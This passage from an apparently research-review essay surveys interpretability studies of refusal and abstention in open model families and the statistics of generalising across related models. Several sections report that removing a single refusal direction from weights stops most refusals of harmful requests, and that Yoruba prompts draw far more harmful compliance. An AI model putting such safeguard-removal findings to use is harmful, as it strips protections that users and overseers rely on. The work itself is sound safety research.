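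The ten highest-ranked features in each category are more informative. Some recur across categories, such as features for harmful content and for questions that demand impossible knowledge. Others are specific, such as one for instructions to commit crimes and one for requests to draw pictures. The labels are tentative because they depend on the examples shown to the language model that wrote them. For instance, the model labeled one feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" when shown examples from the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" when shown examples from the data about crimes.

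Steering with these features raised refusals in Gemma much as the original directions did. In Llama, steering at the highest strength with the features for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of benign requests but only 59% of harmful ones. The original direction produced a very different trade-off, so the claim that a few features recover the same control is better supported in Gemma than in Llama.

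### One direction across human languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether a model's refusal direction depends on the language of the request. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and studied models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families.

Removing a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had similar effects in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Adding the directions reduced compliance to near zero in most languages. Within each model, the directions for different languages were approximately parallel.

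Yoruba was the main exception. Before any intervention, the three models complied with 57–83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4–10% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced its compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so the refusal direction receives a weaker signal. This fits the division between detecting harm and refusing. Their measure of separation is imperfect, though, since Llama scored higher in Yoruba than in German even though it refused far less often in Yoruba.

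"Universal" here means universal across languages within one model. Prompts in every language pass through the same weights, shaped by the same training. Wang and colleagues also read the directions at formatting tokens after the instruction, which are the same in every language. The German and Thai directions share a coordinate system, so no transfer map is necessary. Llama and Gemma don't share weights, training, formatting tokens or a coordinate system. One model could use a single direction for every language while another used a completely different mechanism, also for every language.

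The experiment found the same pattern separately in several model families, so language-independent refusal directions are probably common. But the team never moved a direction from one model to another, and agreement among 14 languages within one model doesn't show that other models share its direction.

### Which claims hold in which families?

| Claim | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
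| Adding one direction can induce refusal | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Removing one direction can stop most refusals of harmful requests | Supported for Llama 3, but not for Llama 2 with its default system prompt | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| All refusals depend on one direction | Contradicted, including by some safety refusals | Contradicted, but closest to true | Contradicted most clearly | Not tested |

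The claim about inducing refusal is the most secure but the least informative about mechanism, because many directions can trigger the same refusal mechanism. The claim about removal holds for most safety refusals if it means that at least one direction exists whose removal is enough to stop them. That direction isn't unique, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several in Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

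All four of these open-weight families have such a direction. But Llama and Qwen appear in all five main studies and Gemma in four, so most of the later work repeats the result in new versions of the same families. Claude's "refuse and redirect" feature suggests that Claude may have one too, but Anthropic examined the feature mainly on two-option questions. The copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B suggests that some families also have specialised triggers for refusal.

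The evidence so far is consistent with several signals, such as harm and inability, feeding into a partly shared control over refusal. This is an inference from steering and removal experiments, since none of these studies traced the full circuit in several families. The evidence also doesn't establish how models abstain. Joad and colleagues' non-safety categories come closest to testing this, but none isolates questions about people the model has no record of.

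## Has the default-refusal circuit been found in other model families?

Several studies have asked open-weight models about people, films and songs that they may not know. None of them found the whole default-refusal circuit, but some found parts of it. We can divide the circuit into four claims and judge each study by the ones it tests:

1. Signal: the model's activity distinguishes subjects it knows from subjects it doesn't.
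2. Effect: changing this signal changes whether the model declines.
3. Default: when there is no signal either way, the model declines.
4. Inhibition: recognising a subject turns down components that would otherwise make the model decline.

A model that answers by default can satisfy the first two claims, because an "unknown" signal could make it decline. Only the claims about the default and inhibition distinguish this mechanism from the circuit Anthropic described in Claude.

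### Features for known and unknown subjects

The best evidence for the signal comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who searched for it in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each one. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.
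2. They ran prompts about these subjects and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of the name.
3. For each feature $j$ and type of subject $t$, they subtracted the share of unknown subjects that activate it from the share of known ones: $s_{j,t}=f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}-f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$.
4. They chose the feature whose lowest score over the four types was highest, $\arg\max_j \min_t s_{j,t}$. To find a feature for unknown subjects, they reversed the subtraction.

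Taking the lowest score across types favours general features. For example, a hypothetical feature that scores 0.95 on players but 0.10 on songs would rank below one that scores 0.50 on every type. The team also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

The chosen features in Gemma 2 2B react to small changes in a name. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and the other on "Michael Joordan". The best features were in the middle layers of all three models.

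As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| The "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The predictability of the words in a name explains very little of the features' activity. The correlation between that activity and the probability of the current token was at most 0.067 in any of the models.

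This is good evidence that models from two families have a signal for familiar subjects. It is less clear whether the signal represents the subject's fame or the facts the model has stored about it, because models usually store more facts about famous subjects.

### What the features do to refusals

Ferrando and colleagues tested the effect by asking the chat models 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question, then counted the replies that contained phrases commonly used to express a lack of information.

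In Gemma 2 2B, pushing along the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Pushing along the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Gemma 2 9B showed similar but weaker effects.

Llama 3.1 8B also declined more when the team pushed it towards "unknown" and less when they removed the "unknown" direction. But pushing it towards "known" did not reduce refusals, although Llama declined most questions about unknown subjects to begin with and refusals could have fallen a lot.

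Claude seems to differ from Gemma and Llama, where the "unknown" direction had a larger effect than the "known" one. The best-supported part of Anthropic's account is that known-subject features suppress declining. Turning up the "unknown name" features on the Michael Jordan prompt did not make Claude decline. This could be a real difference between families, but the two teams used different tools and intervention strengths, and a single "known" feature may capture only part of what the model recognises.

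The steering vectors in Gemma were also very large, about twice the typical length of the residual stream vector. The team used random features at the same strength as a control. Still, steering can be erratic, as it was for one obscure player, Leo Barnhorst. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave his birthplace as Berlin. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. The team used strengths between 400 and 550 for its main results.

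### Another route from recognition to declining

Recognizing a name might indirectly affect whether the model declines to answer, by controlling whether it looks up facts at all. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather a name into its last token, and later heads extract facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of the later heads promotes the word "Clippers", a team he played for.

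Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attend more to known names. Pushing the model towards "known" increased this attention, and pushing it towards "unknown" reduced it, even for famous names. They compared each feature's effect with the effects of ten random features. The "known" feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and seven in Llama. The "unknown" feature lowered it significantly more than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B.

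A model may decline to answer because it failed to retrieve a fact. This mechanism differs from one in which recognition inhibits a "can't answer" feature. Anthropic's attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they would not reveal the retrieval route in Claude even if it existed there. Researchers could separate the two mechanisms by holding attention patterns fixed while steering the model towards "unknown". If the model still declines more often, there must also be a route that doesn't depend on changes in attention patterns.

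### Did chat training reuse a mechanism of the base model?

Features from Gemma's base model also changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer from this that fine-tuning repurposed an existing recognition mechanism.

The removal experiment supports this better than the steering does, since strong steering can affect refusals through a direction that the chat model doesn't normally use. Removing a direction should reduce refusals only if the chat model depends on it or if the removal causes general damage. The team used random features to control for general damage in the steering experiment but reports no such control for removal. Removing random directions from the weights in the same way would provide one.

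If the inference is right, it would help explain why Gemma and Llama both have the signal. But it wouldn't mean that chat training connected the signal to declining in the same way in both families, and the effect of the "known" direction suggests the connections may differ.

### What happens without the signal?

None of these experiments was designed to test whether models decline by default, but removing the "unknown" direction comes close. On questions about unknown subjects, the "known" feature is already mostly inactive, so removing the "unknown" direction leaves the model with little signal about whether it knows the subject. If the models declined by default, they should have kept declining, but both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B declined less.

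This suggests that the models answer by default. It is the most relevant evidence on these two models, but it isn't decisive. The chat models might use the same direction to decline, in which case removing it would also weaken any default refusal. They might also have other recognition features that remained active.

The new songs allow a cleaner test that requires no intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, 6% of them activated the "known" feature and 53% the "unknown" one, so at least 41% activated neither. Researchers could ask the chat model about the songs that activated neither feature and count how often it declines, which Ferrando and colleagues did not report.

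Behavioural evidence from other models is mixed. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B seems to attempt an answer by default, but an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model declined nearly all of Ferrando and colleagues' questions about basketball players. Those refusals could reflect a default, or the model could have been detecting unfamiliar names, since many of the players are obscure.

### Circuit tracing in open models

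Attribution graphs could test more directly for default refusal and its inhibition, because they show what activates the features for declining. The tools now work on several open model families. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) used them to examine 20 responses from small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to messages expressing suicidal thoughts. It describes which concepts recur in the graphs and makes no causal claims. The Qwen graphs are also indirect, because Qwen2.5-1.5B had no suitable transcoder and its responses had to be analysed using Qwen3-1.7B. The study shows that tracing across families is feasible, but it doesn't concern abstention.

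A 2026 forum post, which is weaker evidence than a paper, applied circuit tracing to the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin prompts in English and Arabic. On the English Batkin prompt, boosting the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. The effect disappeared at higher strengths. On the Arabic version, a boost of the normal size raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but doubling the boost lowered it to 5.2%.

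The boosted features probably include ones for basketball itself, so the result doesn't isolate recognition. The controls were also unfavourable. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt hurt the right answer no more than removing the same number of random features. Removing the 106 features that were active for three famous subjects but none of the invented ones had little effect. Either recognition is spread over many features in Gemma, or this kind of transcoder splits it up.

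The post reports no default refusal in a base model without a chat format. Claude also guesses a sport for Batkin when there is no chat format, so the two results don't conflict. Tracing the same question in the chat versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen would be more informative.

### Steering three families towards "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect in a third family by steering their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. Before steering, the models declined to answer 57–78% of the questions.

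They sorted the wrong answers by how stable they were. If none of a model's six answers was correct and its main wrong answer recurred in at most two of the five random samples, the question counted as an uncertain error. If the wrong answer recurred in at least four, it was a confident error. They then pushed each model towards "unknown" and compared the results with a random direction at the same side-effect budget:

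| Rise in abstention (percentage points) | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The direction clearly has more effect than a random one. But the gap between uncertain and confident errors comes partly from how they are defined. A sampled response could be an abstention, so some uncertain errors were questions that the model had already declined in several of its samples. A small push is enough to change the answer to such a question. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed harder along the random direction, this also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones.

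Steering towards "unknown" also did little to retrieve knowledge. When the main answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was correct, steering corrected the main answer in 11% of cases in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, while the random direction corrected 6–9%.

### What does the "unknown" direction represent?

The direction runs from the average activity on questions with at least one correct answer to the average on questions with none. The second group includes every question that the model simply declined without producing a correct sample. In Llama, these made up 82% of the group, so we can split the direction into two parts:

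$$\Delta\mu = 0.82\,(\mu_{\text{declined}}-\mu_{\text{correct}})+0.18\,(\mu_{\text{wrong}}-\mu_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{correct}}$ is the average for questions with at least one correct answer. If the model's average activity were the same before right and wrong answers, the last term would be zero, and the "unknown" direction would only distinguish questions the model was about to decline. Steering the model along this direction would still make it abstain more often, even though it had no signal for missing knowledge. The share of declined questions was even higher in Qwen, at 92%, and lower in Gemma, at 68%.

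Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge this confound. A simple fix would be to compute a direction from wrong answers alone, which they did not do. If a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones also made the models decline, that would be much better evidence that a knowledge signal affects declining.

The same problem limits what we can learn from transferring the direction between models. A probe for "unknown" kept 89–96% of its above-chance performance after transfer, while a transferred steering vector had 30–79% of the effect on uncertain errors that the receiving model's own vector had. So the three families share something that a linear map can transfer, but it could be a signal for missing knowledge, for being about to decline, or for obscure subjects.

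A probe that detected only how obscure a subject is could plausibly work in all three models, because the models partly agreed on which questions they could not answer (Cohen's kappa was 0.56–0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). To rule this out, researchers could test the transferred probe on questions that one model can answer and another can't.

### Confidence compared with a threshold

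A rival account is that the model estimates how likely its answer is to be right and abstains when that estimate falls below a threshold, rather than declining by default. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this account on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

They turned 1,000 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The models first had to choose an answer, and the team measured their confidence from the probability of the chosen option, calibrated on other questions. When the models then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain, their earlier confidence predicted whether they would abstain.

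For GPT-4o, the fitted rule has roughly this form, leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-C)/\tau}}$$

$C$ is the model's confidence, $T$ is the threshold and $\tau$ sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. With $T=77\%$ and $\tau$ about 20 points, the model abstains about 73% of the time at a confidence of 57%, half the time at 77%, and about 27% of the time at 97%. This gradual change doesn't look much like a switch. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or wording, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

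The team also asked the models to rate their confidence in words. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities, although they were worse at predicting which answers were right. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of the chosen answer.

The causal evidence comes only from Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran and colleagues computed a direction from 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Steering it one way or the other along this direction lowered the rate to as little as 7.0% or raised it to as much as 66.5%.

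They report that a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real options accounted for 67% of this effect. That figure deserves little weight because the model abstains exactly when the fifth option is more probable than the best real one, so the supposed cause and the outcome are nearly the same quantity. They also defined high and low confidence by the difference between those two probabilities. The direction may therefore contain a preference for abstaining as well as confidence, much like the "unknown" direction on PopQA.

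The four models seem to share the form of the rule but not its settings. Their abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and when the team told them to use a particular threshold, they gave it different weights relative to their own confidence. Gemma hardly abstained until the team rewrote the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the team left it out of the analysis, and the study therefore doesn't show that the account holds in the Llama family. That low rate also suggests that whether a model declines depends heavily on the task, since Llama 3.1 8B declined most of Ferrando and colleagues' open questions about unknown subjects.

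Kumaran and colleagues present their account as a description of what the models compute, not of the components that compute it, so the account could also be true of a model that has a default-refusal circuit.

### Telling a threshold from a default

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Suppose a model has a constant push $d$ towards declining, and a signal $c$ reduces that push by $kc$. It declines when

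$$d-kc>0,\qquad\text{or equivalently when}\qquad c<\frac{d}{k}$$

With $d=3$ and $k=4$, the model declines whenever $c$ is below 0.75. A default that a signal gradually weakens is a threshold on that signal, so finding that abstention changes smoothly with confidence is not evidence against a default.

The accounts differ in which signal matters. In Anthropic's account, recognising a subject suppresses the model's tendency to decline, even if it can't supply the requested fact. In the threshold account, answering requires confidence in a particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues could read almost nothing about confidence from Gemma 3 27B's activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, but they could read it after the model had processed the options. Ferrando and colleagues' recognition features, by contrast, are active at the name.

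An experiment could use this difference. One of Kumaran and colleagues' questions asks who won an engineering award in 2010, and "Golden Gate" is among the wrong options. If researchers replaced the other wrong options with equally absurd ones, the model's confidence would rise while the question and its subject stayed the same. In the opposite test, they would silence the recognition signal but hold confidence at its normal value:

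| Change | If recognition switches off a default | If confidence meets a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Make the wrong options absurd | Declining stays the same | Declining falls |
| Silence recognition, hold confidence fixed | Declining rises | Declining stays the same |

To hold confidence fixed, researchers would need a confidence direction that excludes the decision to abstain, which they could compute from prompts that offer no such option. If both changes affected whether the model declines, it would be using both signals, which seems quite possible. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with open questions in a chat, because choosing a fifth option may involve different components from apologising for not knowing a person.

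### Which models have which parts?

In the table, "partly shown" means that the effect was weak, inconsistent or confounded. The evidence for the signal and its effect covers several families, but no study here directly tests the default outside Claude.

| Model and study | Signal | Effect on declining | Declining by default | Inhibition by recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Shown | Shown | Partly shown, mainly from the graph | Partly shown, not reliable on every prompt |
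| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Ferrando and colleagues) | Shown | Shown, weaker in 9B | Not tested directly; removal in 2B points the other way | Partly shown; "known" has a small effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Ferrando and colleagues) | Shown | Shown for "unknown" | Not tested directly; removal points the other way | Tested, but "known" did not reduce refusals |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B (Sadeghi and Becker) | Partly shown, mixed with the decision to decline | Partly shown, for the same reason | Not tested | Not tested |
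| Gemma 3 27B (Kumaran and colleagues) | Partly shown, for confidence | Partly shown, for confidence | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B (Kumaran and colleagues) | Partly shown, from outputs only | Not tested by changing the signal | Not tested | Not tested |

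## How much agreement would justify calling an abstention mechanism general?

Before calling an abstention mechanism general, researchers have to decide how closely two models must agree for their mechanisms to count as the same. They also have to decide how many models must agree before they can reasonably expect to find the mechanism in an untested model. These two decisions are easy to confuse. Almost identical circuits in two models are weak evidence about a third, and fifty models whose circuits loosely resemble each other may not share a circuit.

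### How closely must two models agree?

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set cutoffs of 0.8 for strong transfer and 0.5 for weak transfer. They describe these as round values rather than estimates, and they also report the shares themselves.

Choosing the cutoff beforehand matters because the verdict depends so much on it. Of the 12 steering transfers Sadeghi and Becker tested, two reached 0.8, five reached 0.7 and nine reached 0.6. A researcher who picked the cutoff afterwards could report either that steering vectors usually transfer or that they rarely do. A fixed rule also keeps researchers from counting near misses as successes. In another test, Sadeghi and Becker required a direction to steer at least 10% better than the standard one. The largest gain for truthfulness was 9.6%, so they reported a failure.

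The values 0.8 and 0.5 are still arbitrary, and they mean different things on different scales. All 12 carried probes counted as strong when scored by AUROC, but none would have if scored by the distance between the two classes. With the second score, all 12 comparisons would probably have been inconclusive, not just nine.

A cutoff of 0.8 also doesn't account for the limit on transfer between retrained copies of the same model. Suppose a steering vector kept only 85% of its effect when moved between two retrained copies of Qwen. The truthfulness vector kept 69% when moved from Gemma to Qwen, which would be $0.69/0.85\approx0.81$ of the most we could reasonably expect, enough to count as strong.

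Researchers would do better to take the thresholds from measured floors and ceilings. They could call a mechanism shared if two families agree about as well as the less similar pairs of retrained copies do, not shared if their agreement is no higher than the 95th percentile of scrambled comparisons, and partly shared if it falls in between. The whole confidence interval should clear the threshold, because a best estimate can depend on very few cases. One of Sadeghi and Becker's verdicts on Gemma rested on comparing four lost answers with five.

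The default needs a different kind of threshold because the protocol's 70% cutoff applies to each model separately. Two models agree if both decline by default. Researchers can check whether moving the cutoff to 60% or 80% changes any model's classification.

### Which models is the claim about?

A sample supports a general claim only about the population it represents. Trott points out that nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be. Cognitive science has a similar problem, because it has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. The problem may be worse for language models, since existing models reflect developers' research and commercial interests and cover the space of possible models unevenly.

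For the default-refusal circuit, a sensible population might be chat assistants that decline at least some questions about subjects they don't know. This excludes base models and chat models that always guess. A study should report how many chat models it excluded for always guessing.

### Why 12 models are not 12 independent cases

Even a large sample of models can contain few independent cases, because models are related. A lineage is a group of models linked by descent. Models in a lineage may share weights, as when two teams fine-tune the same base model. They may share training data, since most developers use much of the same web text and some use the same public collections of example dialogues. Or one model may have been trained on another's outputs, which is called distillation. A distilled model could learn from the other model's replies when to say "I don't know", even if the two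 have different designs.

Anthropologists have dealt with this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor compared customs of marriage and descent in 350 cultures and inferred a general sequence of social development. Francis Galton objected that cultures may share a custom because they borrowed it or inherited it from common ancestors. *Parasites and politics* explains that such customs are duplicate copies, not independent outcomes of a cause. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* likewise warns against treating nations as separate data points.

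The mistake can create a false finding. *From Text to Thought* describes a well-known link between a culture's rate of infectious disease and its political conservatism. The link loses statistical significance when researchers control for language families and geographic regions.

Anthropologists partly address the problem by choosing cultures that are far apart. One standard sample contains 186 cultures, drawn from about 200 groups of closely related cultures. Even in that sample, clusters of three to ten societies shared similarities. Researchers could similarly take one language model from each lineage, but developers often don't disclose what they trained on.

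### Reconstructing family trees from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, try to recover these relationships from what models write. They borrow a method from population genetics, treating an unfinished text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of it:

1. Give every model the same unfinished texts and sample several continuations of each. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 texts and 32 samples.
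2. Keep only the first four characters of each continuation, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable.
3. Calculate the similarity of each pair of models from how often they produce the same continuation.
4. Convert the similarities to distances, and build a tree that places similar models on nearby branches.

If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of text $g$ that begin with $a$, and $P_2(a\mid g)$ is the same for the second model, the similarity is

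$$S=\frac{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g,a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance is $-\ln S$. For example, suppose there is one text with two possible continuations. One model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, and the other chooses each half the time. The similarity is $0.5/\sqrt{0.68\times0.5}\approx0.86$, and the distance is about 0.15.

Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It recovered the known family tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B and grouped most models by family. But it mixed together OPT, Pythia and Falcon, three families from different developers. Yax and colleagues link this to training data, which for all three families included versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The three families might therefore not count as independent evidence.

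The tree is useful as a warning that models may be related, but it doesn't prove descent. The distances predict benchmark scores fairly well, so two models might be close partly because they are similarly capable. Standard tree methods assume that common ancestors are extinct, but Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants. For closed models, the chat interface adds hidden text to the prompt, which makes the comparison less reliable.

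### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Another sign of relatedness is how often models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of over 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

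Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. If the same is true of mechanisms, new models from different developers may be less independent than older ones.

Models from different companies may share an undisclosed origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. A careful study would probably count these two models as one.

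However, models can make the same mistakes for reasons other than common ancestry. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. The agreement expected from random choice is therefore too low a baseline, since some questions would mislead even models with nothing in common.

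If answering questions about people pushes every model towards declining by default, unrelated models will agree, and a general mechanism should produce that agreement. A correction for relatedness should therefore remove only the agreement that comes from descent. This is hard to separate from agreement that comes from the task when all the available models share the same task and much of the same data.

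Whether two models count as related also depends on the part of the circuit. If recognition forms during pretraining and the default forms during chat training, Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model built on its base may have inherited the same recognition signal but learned their defaults separately. They might count as one case for recognition and two for the default, provided that their fine-tuning data really differed.

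### How many independent models is a sample worth?

Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. Suppose each of $K$ models has a circuit with probability $p$, and any two models have a correlation of $c$. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for yes-or-no outcomes, the observed share of models with the circuit has the variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\big(1+(K-1)c\big)$$

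For independent models, $c=0$ and the variance is $p(1-p)/K$. The correlated sample is therefore as informative about $p$ as an independent sample of size

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.2$ independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only $1/0.391\approx2.6$.

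Choosing models from different developers hardly reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.39 between families and about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

These figures measure the correlation between models' errors, and their mechanisms could be more or less correlated. Some of the correlation may also come from the items. Kohli grouped the items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and this disagreement explained little of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. But an item that is easy for people may still mislead language models.

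*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a higher correlation of about 0.52 between five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. I would give this figure less weight because it covers all the models' outputs, not only their mistakes, so models that correctly flagged the same packages would also look dependent.

### What 12 successes can rule out

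The numbers in this example are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose researchers find the default-refusal circuit in all 12 chat models they test. If a share $q$ of the population lacks the circuit, 12 independent models would all have it with probability $(1-q)^{12}$. The 95% upper bound on exceptions is the largest $q$ for which this probability is still 5%:

$$(1-q)^{12}=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/12}\approx0.22$$

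So even with 12 independent models and no failures, about one model in five could be an exception.

Now suppose the sample consists of four Llama, four Qwen and four Gemma models, and the correlation within each family is 0.8. The effective number is

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{12}{1+3\times0.8}\approx3.5$$

and the bound becomes $1-0.05^{1/3.5}$, or about 57%. More than half of all chat models could lack the circuit.

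The calculation assumes that the families are independent, that every pair of models within a family is equally correlated, that the method makes no mistakes, and that the models are a random draw from the population. The correlation of 0.8 is invented. The effective number comes from the variance of an average, so using it for an unbroken run of successes is an approximation, though it seems adequate here. If each family has an 80% chance of being uniform and a 20% chance of consisting of four independent models, the correlation is still 0.8 and the exact bound is about 55%.

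Independence between families is the most doubtful assumption. As a rough test of how much it matters, we can borrow Kohli's correlation of 0.39 for models from different families. Each model has three relatives within its family and eight models outside it, so the effective number is $12/(1+3\times0.8+8\times0.39)\approx1.8$:

| Assumption about the 12 models | Effective number | 95% upper bound on exceptions |
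|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12 | 22% |
| Correlation of 0.8 within families, families independent | 3.5 | 57% |
| Correlation of 0.8 within families and 0.39 between them | 1.8 | 80% |

The last row may be too pessimistic, since some of Kohli's correlation probably comes from the task. The 12 models can't show which row is right, because they all have the circuit and estimating a correlation requires variation. Researchers would have to estimate it from other mechanisms, for instance by testing the same models for 20 other circuits and checking how often related models both have or both lack each circuit.

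Testing more members of the same families barely lowers the bound. If the families are independent and the correlation within them is 0.8, each family counts as at most $1/0.8=1.25$ independent models, however many members researchers test. With three families, the bound can't fall below about 55%. Testing one model from each of 12 unrelated families would lower it to 22%.

### What if the method misses some circuits?

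So far, we have assumed that the detection method is perfect. Suppose instead that it finds the circuit in only 70% of the models that have it. If all 12 models have the circuit, we would expect to detect it in $12\times0.7=8.4$ of them on average, and in between seven and ten about 80% of the time. Researchers who found it in eight might conclude that a third of the models lack the circuit, even though all 12 have it.

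If researchers know the detection rate $d$ and the false-positive rate $f$, they can correct the observed share:

$$\text{estimated share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-f}{d-f}$$

If a test detects the circuit in eight of 12 models, with a detection rate of 0.7 and no false positives, the estimated share of models with the circuit is $0.667/0.7\approx0.95$. With a detection rate of 0.9, the estimate is only 0.74. It therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, and 12 models are too few to make it precise. Even if the models are independent and the detection rate is exactly 0.7, up to 44% of the population could still lack the circuit.

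The share of models in which the method finds the copying circuit, a positive control, gives a first estimate of the detection rate. But copying is probably easier to find than abstention, so this estimate may be too high.

A closer control would plant the circuit. Researchers could do it in four steps:

1. Fine-tune several base models to decline by default, for example on dialogues in which the assistant answers only about a listed set of invented people.
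2. Confirm that each model has the planted default by asking about invented people who aren't on the list and making requests that name nobody.
3. Give these models to a team that doesn't know which ones contain the circuit, mixed with models fine-tuned to answer by default.
4. Count how many planted circuits the team finds, and how often it reports one in the other models.

The counts estimate $d$ and $f$. Twenty planted circuits would give only a rough figure. If the team found 14, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 88%. Planted circuits might also be simpler than the ones that form in ordinary training, so it would help to vary how strongly the researchers train them.

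The controls have to cover every family. A method might find 90% of the circuits in Llama and 40% of those in Gemma, perhaps because it relies on sparse autoencoders that work less well in Gemma. With four models from each family, it would find the circuit in an average of 3.6 Llama models and 1.6 Gemma models, even if all eight had it.

### A ladder of claims

The evidence that a claim needs depends on how far it reaches. For the default-refusal circuit, we can distinguish four claims:

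| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This model has the circuit | Interventions on new questions, including silencing the recognition signals. The result recurs in repeated runs, and an answer-by-default circuit fits worse. |
| This family has it | The same tests on several sizes and versions, with some repeated fine-tuning runs |
| The tested open families have it | The same tests in every family, with the detection rate measured in each |
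| Assistant models in general have it | A defined population, many separate lineages, some access to closed models, and an explanation that predicts results in new lineages |

Relatedness strengthens a claim about one family, even though it makes Qwen models poor evidence about Llama. Suppose half of all models have the circuit, and the correlation within families is 0.8. Once researchers find the circuit in one Qwen model, the chance that another Qwen model has it rises from 50% to $0.5+0.8\times0.5=90\%$. Still, a family's training can change between versions, so researchers should state which versions the claim covers.

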